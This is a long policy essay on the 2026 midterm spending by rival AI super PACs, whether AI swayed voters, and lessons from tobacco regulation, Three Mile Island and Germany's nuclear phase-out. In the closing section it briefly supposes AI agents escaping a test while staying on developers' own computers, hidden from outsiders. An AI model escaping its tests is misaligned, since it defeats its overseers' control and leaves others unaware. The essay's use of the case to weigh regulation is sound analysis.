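Adam Kovacevich, a former Google executive who now runs the technology trade group Chamber of Progress, thinks the two networks exist because of each other. He told Fortune that Leading the Future was a response to Anthropic's support for state AI laws.

### Children in the advertising

Public First Action ran advertisements promoting KOSA, Marsha Blackburn's bill, although it contains nothing about frontier models. The ads were most likely meant to reward Blackburn, a Republican, for helping to defeat the 2025 moratorium, which was a sensible way to win allies in the Senate. But she was also negotiating the White House's offer to trade KOSA for a freeze on state AI laws. Making KOSA more popular made that trade more attractive, and Public First wanted to stop the freeze more than anything else.

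Leading the Future also claimed to protect children. Its co-founder Josh Vlasto says it supports a national framework "with strong and smart guardrails". When both sides promise to protect children, the promise doesn't help voters tell them apart. Voters would have to know which state laws a national framework would remove, and they won't learn that from a 30-second advertisement.

Koltai looked at more than 300 online video campaigns and found that the advertisements often didn't mention AI. Think Big told voters in Utah that the Democrat Ben McAdams had "fought back against MAGA", while American Mission called Chris Gober, a Republican in Texas, a "MAGA warrior". Leading the Future funded both advertisements. The groups that Public First Action funds also left AI out of advertisements backing the Republican Carlos De La Cruz and the Democrat Colin Allred in Texas.

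This probably made sense to the consultants, who want their candidate to win and will use whatever works. It also makes a victory by one of these candidates very poor evidence of what voters think about AI. A network can still hope to gain a member of Congress who is grateful for its support.

### The New York primary

The biggest contest between the networks came in June, in the Democratic primary for New York's 12th congressional district in Manhattan. Alex Bores, a state assemblyman, had co-written the RAISE Act, New York's frontier safety law, and Leading the Future made him its main target. *Anthropic and OpenAI waged a $27 million proxy war* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that Leading the Future spent $8 million against him and AI safety groups spent $19 million for him. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that about $15 million of the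 money supporting him came from Public First. The $19 million was about two-thirds of everything AI safety PACs had spent on elections by then.

Bores came second to Micah Lasher, who won with 39% of the vote. In his victory speech, Lasher told "the two big AI companies" that he would take his cues from neither on "protecting our kids, our jobs, our environment". Lasher had himself co-sponsored the RAISE Act and supported a pause on building data centres.

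So neither network got the result it wanted. Leading the Future defeated one supporter of AI regulation, but the winner was another, who by October was endorsing "aggressive federal regulation" of AI companies. Public First spent nearly twice as much on the race as Leading the Future but could not claim to have elected a champion of AI safety.

Nathan Calvin of Encode, the youth-led group that also supported Utah's bill, argues that the attacks helped Bores. He told Axios that Bores was polling in single digits before Leading the Future got involved and finished within a few thousand votes of winning. That is possible, but $19 million of friendly advertising would also have raised his numbers. Lasher was the favourite throughout and had $10 million of support from Michael Bloomberg, the former mayor. With so many large influences on one race, nobody can isolate the effect of any one.

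Kovacevich suggests that the real audience was other politicians. A PAC that spends $8 million against one state legislator is warning the rest that supporting regulation may hurt them politically. Bores's loss could have helped the industry in this way even if the industry's money did not cause it, because a nervous legislator in another state sees only that he was attacked and lost.

Some evidence suggests that the threat did not work. On the same day as the New York primary, Doug Fiefia, the sponsor of HB 286, won his race for a seat in the Utah Senate after criticising AI super PACs and the wealth of the technology industry. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* concluded that challenging the industry was not hurting candidates politically. But Fiefia is only one case, and the industry spent far less than $8 million on stopping him. The contest over state legislatures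 had also only started. By August, super PACs on both sides were spending on state races, according to *AI super PACs flood money into state elections* (Chenoweth, 2026). These races matter more than Congress for frontier safety as long as the only frontier safety laws are state laws.

### The autumn

Leading the Future's campaign then faltered. *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026) reported in mid-October that the group had received no new donations in the previous quarter and had spent only $28.4 million on races. Brockman had withdrawn a $25 million gift after OpenAI's staff objected. Ron Conway, another large donor, regretted contributing, according to a colleague. Altman said that month that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

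Some of the network's remaining choices were odd, such as spending $200,000 to support Nathaniel Moran, a Republican congressman who had co-sponsored the AI Kill Switch Act. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) attributes the change of tactics to hostility from both parties.

Meanwhile, new safety PACs were raising money. One of them, Tomorrow Together, announced $4 million in spending. Public First gave another $3 million to a super PAC supporting Scott Wiener, the California state senator who wrote SB 1047 and SB 53 and was running for Congress.

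Hashim and Irwin blame Leading the Future's troubles mainly on a bad bet that voters would tolerate preemption of state rules without federal ones to replace them. They write for Transformer, whose earlier reporting on the PAC helped stir up OpenAI's staff, so they are not detached observers, but the donations and withdrawals are matters of record.

### What happened in November

Democrats won both houses of Congress by margins that surprised almost everyone. AI super PACs had spent $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats, with little visible effect. Leading the Future's largest investment in a competitive general election was in South Carolina, where two linked PACs spent $4.8 million supporting the Republican Senate candidate, Darline Graham. Annie Andrews, who called Graham "Data Center Darline," defeated her.

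A super PAC chooses its races, so it can always report a good win rate by giving small sums to many candidates who are certain to win. According to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026), Fairshake, the main cryptocurrency PAC, claimed success in about 92% of its races. It won all 74 in which its candidate was the favourite, but only 10 of the 18 that were competitive. Leading the Future also put most of its general election money into safe seats.

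The day after the election, White (2026), in *Crypto and AI's $250 million election goes sideways*, counted twelve competitive races with a result. The cryptocurrency and AI PACs had backed the losing side in nine of them, and had spent $74.7 million on losing sides and $28.3 million on winning ones. Most of this was cryptocurrency money, so the totals are better evidence of the limits of super PACs than of voters' views of AI.

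The Democratic wave explains much of the contrast that *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (Hashim, Transformer, 2026) draws between Leading the Future's defeat and the safety PACs' big wins. Fortune's tally of the closest races, which Stan cites, found that most Republicans backed by either AI network lost. If a candidate's position on AI had moved many votes, the Republicans Public First backed should have done noticeably better than those Leading the Future backed. A candidate's party seems to have mattered much more than which network backed them.

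### Did AI decide any races?

Very few voters said AI was their main concern. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) collected the polling a few days before the vote. In a national New York Times/Siena poll that let people name any issue, fewer than 0.5% chose AI or data centres as the most important one for their vote, against 22% for the economy. In battleground states, the share was under 1%. In a Reuters/Ipsos poll, 3% said AI was the country's most important problem. Earlier in the year, AI came 29th of 39 issues in a survey of more than 6,000 people by the Democratic polling firm Blue Rose Research, though its importance had risen more than any other issue's.

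Campaigns treated AI as more important than that. In almost half of the key House battlegrounds, the Democrats' national campaign committee mentioned AI or data centres in the guidance it posts for friendly groups. Technology and AI came sixth among topics in Democratic advertising. Democrats in more than 130 federal and governors' races ran advertisements against technology companies or data centres, according to a Semafor analysis quoted in *A generative election* (Merchant, 2026). In Florida, the attorney general, James Uthmeier, advertised his lawsuit against OpenAI. One advertisement in Montana featured the safety researcher Paul Christiano warning that AI might cause human extinction, although that message performs worst in tests.

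Campaigns pay for a lot of private polling, though they can be wrong and consultants copy each other. An issue can be useful in an attack even if it is nobody's first concern. "My opponent gave tax breaks to a data centre" is partly about AI but mostly about electricity bills and favours for the rich.

Carson argues that politics is about "stitching together intense voters", even when they are a small share of the electorate. Gun rights and abortion have worked this way for decades. The approach looks less promising for AI in 2026. In a House race with 300,000 votes, 0.5% is 1,500 people. If all of them switched sides because of AI, the margin would move by 3,000 votes, or one percentage point, and most of them would surely have voted the same way regardless. A one-point shift can decide a very close race, but it can't explain a wave election.

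Other observers give AI a larger role in the Democrats' victories. The Information's *Six Ways the Blue Wave Could Shake Up AI, Crypto and Tech* attributes the victories at least partly to voters' anxiety about AI and technology, and Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, writes that anger over data centres contributed to them. The best evidence for this view is that voters rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local ballot measures, including one that added a ban to the city charter of Edgewater, Florida. Those votes clearly show opposition to data centres, but they took place where opponents had already organised, often against a particular project.

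Hashim concludes that AI decided few votes outside such local contests. Irwin, Hashim and Ford (2026) add in *Will Democrats splinter on AI?* that it was connected to concerns that did decide votes, including the economy and a sense that the government serves the wealthy. This seems about right, and it comes from writers who would have had every reason to claim that AI decided the election.

The results provide even less evidence about how child safety affected votes. The AI issue on voters' ballots was data centres, and the Democrats' advertising relied on tax breaks and electricity bills. The effect of child safety was also hard to test because candidates in both parties had adopted the cause, as in the Texas Senate race.

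### The opening after the election

An election can change AI policy even if AI did not affect the result. With 56 seats, Senate Democrats need four Republicans to overcome a filibuster. Hashim expects Congress to pass a bill stronger than the FRONTIER Act in the first months of 2027, with mandatory testing and government approval for the most powerful models. He thinks members will be less afraid of industry money and AI companies will soften their opposition. President Trump would still have to sign the bill. Hashim thinks he might, but mostly because of guesses about Trump's mood after a defeat.

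Irwin and colleagues are more cautious, arguing that Democrats won with many different kinds of candidate and little agreement about AI, and that voters in 2028 will judge them on whether they notice any difference in their daily lives. That is a problem for frontier safety, because if a law on catastrophic risk works, voters see no change and have no reason to thank the politicians who passed it. Parents would notice a new limit on their child's chatbot, and households would notice a lower electricity bill.

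In *The Next Three Phases of AI Politics*, Leicht advised people with AI proposals to prepare for the period just after the midterms and pass something before the next primaries begin. The children's bills and the frontier bills all lapse in early January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them and compete for committee time in the same few months.

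## Earlier cases: cigarettes and nuclear power

Most of the public's alarm about AI concerns children, jobs and data centres, not catastrophe. Americans have regulated dangerous industries in similar conditions before. In the 1990s, anti-smoking campaigners talked mostly about children, although almost everyone dying from smoking was an adult. After the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant, many people feared reactors more than coal plants, which killed far more people. Alarm about smoking eventually led to rules on the largest hazard, while fear of reactors made them safer but also led some utilities, and later Germany, to burn more coal.

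### Smoking policy narrows to minors

About 42% of American adults smoked in 1965, the year after the Surgeon General reported that smoking causes lung cancer. Congress responded by requiring a mild warning on packets, and the same law stopped states from requiring a stronger one. A later version also overrode state rules on cigarette advertising, and in 1992 the Supreme Court held that it barred some lawsuits by smokers who said companies had failed to warn them. Critics of AI preemption fear that a weak federal rule would similarly shield the AI industry from stronger state ones.

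Legislators agreed on protecting children from tobacco even when they could not agree on restricting adults. The Synar Amendment of July 1992, named after Representative Mike Synar of Oklahoma, required every state to ban tobacco sales to under-18s and to enforce the ban. SAMHSA, the federal agency in charge, describes the rules in *About the Synar Amendment and Program*. Since 1996 states have had to make unannounced inspections every year, and no more than 20% of shops may fail. A state that fell short could lose 40% of its federal grant for preventing and treating addiction.

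In August 1996 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) went further by declaring nicotine a drug and cigarettes a device for delivering it. The U.S. Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Brown & Williamson Tobacco Corporation* (2000) summarises the resulting rule. It required shops to check photo identification for anyone under 27. It banned vending machines, except in places closed to minors, and billboards within 1,000 feet of a school or playground. Most printed advertisements had to be plain black text on white. The rule did not change cigarettes themselves or limit how many an adult could buy.

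The FDA had a good argument for concentrating on children. It found that 82% of adult smokers had smoked their first cigarette before they were 18, and that people who do not start by then rarely do. It therefore called smoking "a pediatric disease". If fewer children started, smoking's toll of more than 400,000 American deaths a year would eventually fall. But that would take decades, since a 15-year-old who stayed off cigarettes in 1997 would not turn 60 until 2042. The rule also did little for the roughly 48 million adults who already smoked.

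Tobacco companies sued. According to Education Week (2000), only the age limit and the identification check took effect, while the other restrictions stayed on hold. Those two rules required the least of manufacturers.

On 21 March 2000 the Supreme Court rejected the whole rule by 5 votes to 4, as *Supreme Court rules that FDA cannot regulate tobacco industry* reports. Justice Sandra Day O'Connor accepted that tobacco was perhaps the country's most serious public health threat. But she reasoned that the FDA has to keep unsafe drugs and devices off the market, so if its powers covered cigarettes it would have to ban them, which Congress had plainly never wanted. More evidence of harm therefore weakened the agency's legal case. The Court also doubted that Congress would give an agency a decision of such economic and political importance without saying so clearly. A federal agency that tried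 to regulate frontier models under an old consumer statute could lose for the same reason.

### What the age limit achieved

The Synar programme made shops less likely to sell tobacco to minors. About 40% of the retailers that inspectors visited in 1997 did so, compared with 17.4% in 2001, according to SAMHSA. Inspectors measured this by sending teenagers into shops and counting the sales. Regulators could test a chatbot's age check in much the same way.

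The effect on smoking is less certain. *Enforcement of underage sales laws as a predictor of daily smoking* found that better compliance by shops predicted a 20.8% reduction in daily smoking among 15- and 16-year-olds by 2003. It also cites three earlier studies of local ordinances that found no effect on young people's smoking, though it describes those measures as very short-lived. Cigarette prices also rose sharply in those years and national anti-smoking campaigns began, so the estimated effect of shop inspections could easily include part of the effect of these changes.

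In federal school surveys, the share of high school students who had smoked in the past month rose from 27.5% in 1991 to 36.4% in 1997. Congress had passed the Synar Amendment by then, but most states had barely begun to enforce it. The share then fell to 21.9% in 2003 and 6% in 2019.

### The companies' own youth programmes

Tobacco companies had been running their own programmes against youth smoking since the 1980s. Anne Landman, Pamela Ling and Stanton Glantz analysed nearly 500 internal documents that lawsuits had made public. They found no evidence that the programmes ever discussed addiction or the other dangers of smoking, according to UCSF's *Tobacco industry youth anti-smoking programs designed to promote the industry, study shows* (2002), a summary from Ling and Glantz's university. The programmes often presented smoking as an adult choice. The Tobacco Institute, the industry's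 lobby group, hoped this theme "might prevent or delay further regulation of the tobacco industry".

In 1991 Philip Morris wrote that it would judge the success of its youth initiatives by whether there were fewer laws restricting its sales and marketing, and new laws in its favour. Landman and her colleagues found no document in which a company checked whether a programme had reduced smoking.

Other programmes had similar aims. *Ask First, It's the Law*, a page on the corporate-lobbying wiki SourceWatch, quotes a 1990 Philip Morris report. The company saw "It's the Law", a campaign against sales to under-18s, partly as a way to undercut bills by Representative Henry Waxman and Senator Edward Kennedy. Apollonio and Malone (2010) found that the industry designed "We Card", which urged shops to ask for identification, to improve its image and thwart regulation. *Harmful Marketing* describes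 a campaign, supposedly aimed at parents but really at politicians, that companies launched in states considering limits on tobacco marketing.

Some of the advertising may have made things worse. Campaign for Tobacco-Free Kids' *Big Surprise* (2023) cites a study which found that young people who remembered Philip Morris's "Think. Don't Smoke" advertisements thought better of cigarette companies and were less likely to say they would not smoke in the coming year. This is weak evidence that the advertisements caused the difference, because teenagers already drawn to smoking may have noticed them more.

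Internal documents are better evidence of the companies' aims than of their results. The youth programmes did not stop the FDA from issuing its rule or the states from suing.

Some AI companies now support rules on children and chatbots, and the tobacco industry's record is a reason to suspect their motives. OpenAI backed Adam's Law in California, and Google has helped draft state chatbot laws. But the tobacco companies' programmes were voluntary and the companies judged their own results, whereas Adam's Law requires outside audits and allows lawsuits. Nobody has published internal documents showing that an AI company treats child safety as a way to avoid other rules.

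Glantz suggested a test that does not need such documents. If the tobacco industry were serious about youth smoking, he said, it would stop fighting real tobacco control programmes. OpenAI's record on that test is mixed. The company testified in favour of the Illinois frontier safety law, while its president helped fund a campaign to override state AI laws.

### The 1998 settlement and the 2009 law

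The cigarette companies' biggest defeat came from lawsuits over sick adults. In the 1990s states sued to recover the cost of treating smoking-related illness. On 23 November 1998 the four largest companies settled with 46 states, the District of Columbia and five territories, according to Schlinger (2018). The other four states had already made separate deals, according to *The Master Settlement Agreement* (National Association of Attorneys General).

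Under *The Tobacco Master Settlement Agreement*, the companies owed base payments of more than $204 billion by 2025 and must keep paying indefinitely. They also funded a $250 million foundation and $1.45 billion of public education, and agreed not to aim their marketing at minors. They had to dissolve three trade groups and open their internal documents to the public, according to Tobacco Control Laws' *Master Settlement Agreement*. Researchers can now search more than 50 million of those documents online.

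To cover the cost of the settlement, manufacturers raised prices by about 45 cents a packet almost immediately, which discouraged adults as well as teenagers from smoking. Schlinger, a lawyer at the association of attorneys general, credits the settlement with significant reductions in smoking, particularly among the young. Higher taxes and indoor smoking bans also helped. The share of adults who smoked fell from about 24% in 1998 to 21% in 2009 and under 12% in 2022. But the settlement also gave states a financial interest in cigarette sales, because the payments shrink when the companies sell fewer cigarettes.

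*Regulate companies, not children* (2026), from the Institute for Human Rights and Business, compares this year's verdicts against social media companies with the tobacco cases and argues that verdicts cannot replace legislation. That was true of cigarettes. Congress gave the FDA authority over tobacco only in June 2009, eleven years after the settlement and 45 years after the Surgeon General's report.

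Under the 2009 law, the FDA can review new products and order changes to what cigarettes contain, including reductions in nicotine. A nicotine limit would help adults more than any age check, but the agency did not formally propose one until January 2025. Philip Morris supported the law, and smaller rivals complained that the law's marketing limits would protect Philip Morris's position as market leader. Anthropic's support for frontier safety laws raises the same suspicion that regulation would protect a leading company from smaller rivals.

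### Three Mile Island

On 28 March 1979 a valve stuck open at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The operators misread their instruments and cut the flow of cooling water, and about half of the reactor's core melted. The containment building held, very little radiation escaped, and most studies have found no clear effect on the health of people nearby.

Reactors became much safer afterwards. A presidential commission blamed poor training and complacent organisations more than faulty equipment. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which already licensed every reactor, tightened its rules on training, control rooms and emergency plans. By December the electricity companies had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends teams of engineers to inspect its members' plants and reports the results to their chief executives. The companies accepted this scrutiny because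 an accident at one careless plant could close all the others. American reactors produced about 56% of their maximum output in 1980 and about 88% in 2000, partly because they broke down less often.

The accident also discouraged new reactors, though less than people often think. Orders had already dried up in the mid-1970s as electricity demand slowed and interest rates rose, and nuclear output more than doubled during the 1980s as utilities finished reactors they had already begun. But utilities cancelled dozens of other reactors, and coal supplied much of the electricity those would have produced.

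Coal is much deadlier than nuclear power. In a 2007 review, Anil Markandya and Paul Wilkinson estimated that air pollution from European coal plants caused about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour of electricity, against fewer than 0.1 for nuclear power. US nuclear regulators became stricter after Three Mile Island, and in 1985 a federal utility in the Tennessee Valley shut two nuclear plants after more intensive inspections. The economist Edson Severnini found that coal plants replaced almost all the lost output, and that average birth weight fell by about 134 grams in the places where pollution rose most.

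### Germany after Fukushima

The best measurements of this trade-off come from Germany. After the Fukushima accident in Japan in March 2011, an estimated 250,000 Germans joined protests against nuclear power. Angela Merkel's government, which had recently extended the lives of the newest reactors, took eight older ones offline. In May it decided to close all 17 by 2022.

Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha (2020), in *The Private and External Costs of Germany's Nuclear Phase-Out*, estimated what would have happened without the closures. They trained a machine learning model on hourly data from 2010 to 2017 on demand, weather, fuel prices and power plant output to predict how much each plant would produce in any hour. They then ran it with and without the closures. The closures cut nuclear output by an average of 53 terawatt-hours a year. Hard coal plants produced 28.5 terawatt-hours more, gas plants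 8.3 more, and net imports rose by 10.2.

Jarvis and colleagues used each plant's reported emissions to estimate the extra pollution, then applied existing estimates of its health effects. They found more than 1,100 additional deaths a year, about 80% of them from hard coal. They valued the lost lives at $8.7 billion a year, out of a total cost of about $12 billion.

The true number could be much lower. Using readings from pollution monitors near the plants, Jarvis and colleagues also estimated damage of $4.3 billion, or roughly 540 deaths at the same value per life. They prefer the higher figure because this calculation counted fewer pollutants and only people living within 20 kilometres of a plant. The journal version of the paper (Jarvis, Deschenes and Jha, 2022) put the total cost at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, still mostly from deaths. According to Deschenes (2022), in *Out of phase*,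 coal and imports replaced most of the lost output even after the researchers allowed for any extra investment in wind and solar power that the phase-out prompted.

The closures also removed a small chance of a very large disaster. Jarvis and colleagues cite estimates that Fukushima will cost between $330 billion and $750 billion. At the higher figure, spending $12 billion a year is worthwhile only if it removes an accident risk of at least 1.6% a year (12 ÷ 750), or about one in 500 for each of the eight reactors that closed first. At the lowest published cost of the closures, €3 billion a year, the risk would still have to be at least about one in 1,800 per reactor. By 2011 the world had seen two accidents on that scale, Chernobyl and Fukushima, in roughly 14,500 reactor-years of operation, or about one in every 7,000 reactor-years. On these rough figures, the decision was a mistake unless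 German reactors were much more dangerous than average.

Sunstein (2005), in *Precautions against What*, argues that any precaution creates hazards of its own. For example, *Nuclear phase-out would increase pollution deaths, says study*, an article from the industry news service World Nuclear News, reports an MIT estimate that closing every American reactor could cause 5,200 extra pollution deaths in a single year.

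### How vivid cases feed on themselves

In a 2015 survey, 81% of Germans still supported the phase-out. Deschenes suggests that people can easily picture a nuclear accident, especially if they remember Chernobyl, whereas nobody can say which power station caused a particular death from air pollution.

Kuran and Sunstein (1999), in *Availability Cascades and Risk Regulation*, explain how such a difference can turn into policy. People judge how likely a danger is partly by how easily they can think of an example, a shortcut that psychologists call the availability heuristic. After a striking event, some people say publicly that they are worried. Others who know little about the subject take that worry as information and start to worry too. Some have doubts but keep quiet, because doubting in public looks callous. The talk makes the event easier to recall, which creates more worry. Kuran and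 Sunstein call this process an availability cascade, and they call people who deliberately try to start one availability entrepreneurs.

Their main example is Love Canal, a neighbourhood in Niagara Falls, New York, beside a dump holding more than 21,000 tons of chemical waste. In 1978 newspaper stories alarmed a resident, Lois Gibbs, who organised protests and once took a child's coffin to the state capitol to stay in the news. Anyone who questioned the danger risked being accused of joining a cover-up. The state and federal governments moved more than 900 families. In 1980 Congress created Superfund, a programme to clean up toxic waste, and by 1994 had allocated it $13.6 billion.

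Kuran and Sunstein argue that nobody proved a significant health risk at Love Canal. That may be too dismissive, since New York's health department later found somewhat more premature births and birth defects than expected among former residents' children.

Germany's decision fits Kuran and Sunstein's account well. Smoking fits it less neatly, although they list the campaign against smoking among their examples. Cigarettes were killing hundreds of thousands of Americans a year, but each death was too ordinary to make the news. Campaigners who focused on children used a vivid case to draw attention to a danger the public had underestimated for decades. Kuran and Sunstein accept that such campaigns often do good by forcing debate on neglected problems.

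Their theory explains how both true and false beliefs can spread. It is also convenient for people who want the public to worry less. In *Availability Cascades*, the investor Marc Andreessen calls the paper the most important he has come across in 20 years. His firm helps fund Leading the Future's campaign for light regulation of AI. He could be right that some fears of AI are exaggerated, but he would need evidence about the risks themselves to show it.

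### Recurring panics over new media

The psychologist Amy Orben has a related explanation for fears about children and technology. Orben (2020), in *The Sisyphean Cycle of Technology Panics*, describes a cycle of four stages:

1. Parents and commentators become alarmed about a new technology.
2. Politicians take up the cause and ask scientists for answers.
3. Scientists start almost from scratch, because they have no theory that carries over from earlier technologies.
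4. Before they can guide policy, a newer technology arrives and the alarm moves on to it.

In 1941 the paediatrician Mary Preston reported that more than half of the hundreds of children she had studied were severely addicted to radio and film crime dramas. Later generations worried in similar terms about comic books, television and video games.

Chatbots arrived while researchers were still arguing about social media, much as Orben's fourth stage predicts. Her account also suggests that researchers will repeat many of the same studies on chatbots, and that the results will come too late for legislators writing chatbot laws now. *When AI ethicists shoot from the hip*, a June 2026 paper, suggests that some worries about AI may fade as people get used to it, as worries about portable cameras did.

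A fear that faded was not necessarily wrong, because people also get used to real harm. *What I didn't grow up with is dangerous* found that people worry less about a technology they have experienced themselves, but its conclusion warns that a particular new technology may still be dangerous. Social media can help a stranger blackmail a teenager, which radio could not. Cigarettes are the clearest case of people underestimating a familiar danger. By the 1950s, they were so familiar that many people found it hard to believe they were deadly.

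Orben does not recommend waiting for proof. She cites the technology policy theorist David Collingridge, who argued in 1980 that by the time a technology's harms are obvious, society depends on it too much to control it easily. She concludes that policy on new technology will always involve some gambling, but she considers a blanket rule of precaution too extreme.

### Where the comparison with AI holds and where it breaks

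The history of smoking gives some support to the hope that a campaign about children can lead to rules that protect everyone. But the 2009 law came 17 years after the Synar Amendment, and the focus on children helped because nearly all adult smokers had started young. Keeping cigarettes from children therefore also slowly reduced the main hazard. Protecting children from chatbots does not reduce the catastrophic risk from frontier models in that way.

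Cigarettes also stayed much the same as scientists gathered evidence and courts heard cases, while AI developers replace their frontier models every few months. Millions of people died during the decades of delay in acting on tobacco, but later governments could still act on what they had learned. That might not be possible after a loss of control over AI.

Three Mile Island is a more encouraging precedent, because an accident that killed nobody changed an industry within a year. That was possible because a regulator with the power to close plants already existed and the accident was impossible to hide. Pennsylvania's governor advised pregnant women and small children living nearby to leave. The nearest equivalent for AI, the break-in at Hugging Face, had an outside victim that could report it. If agents escaped a test but stayed on the developer's own computers, outsiders might never hear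 of it.

The German case shows the risk that restricting one technology will lead people to use a more harmful one. AI regulation carries a similar risk, but it is harder to measure. Strict rules on careful developers could push users towards careless ones, or delay useful medical research. Jarvis and colleagues could estimate the cost of closing reactors because they had records of every power plant's output and emissions. Nobody has comparable data on what people would use instead of a restricted model.

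The most serious difference is that an AI catastrophe may come without a run of earlier victims. Smoking killed enough people every year for statisticians to measure the danger precisely and for states to add up the medical bills. Even nuclear engineers learn quickly, since the world's roughly 400 reactors add about 400 reactor-years of experience annually. If the chance of an AI catastrophe were 1% a year, the chance of ten years without one would be about 90%. A quiet decade would be almost as likely as if there were no risk, so it would be very weak evidence that the danger was small. It would still reassure most people, because they would have no disaster to recall.
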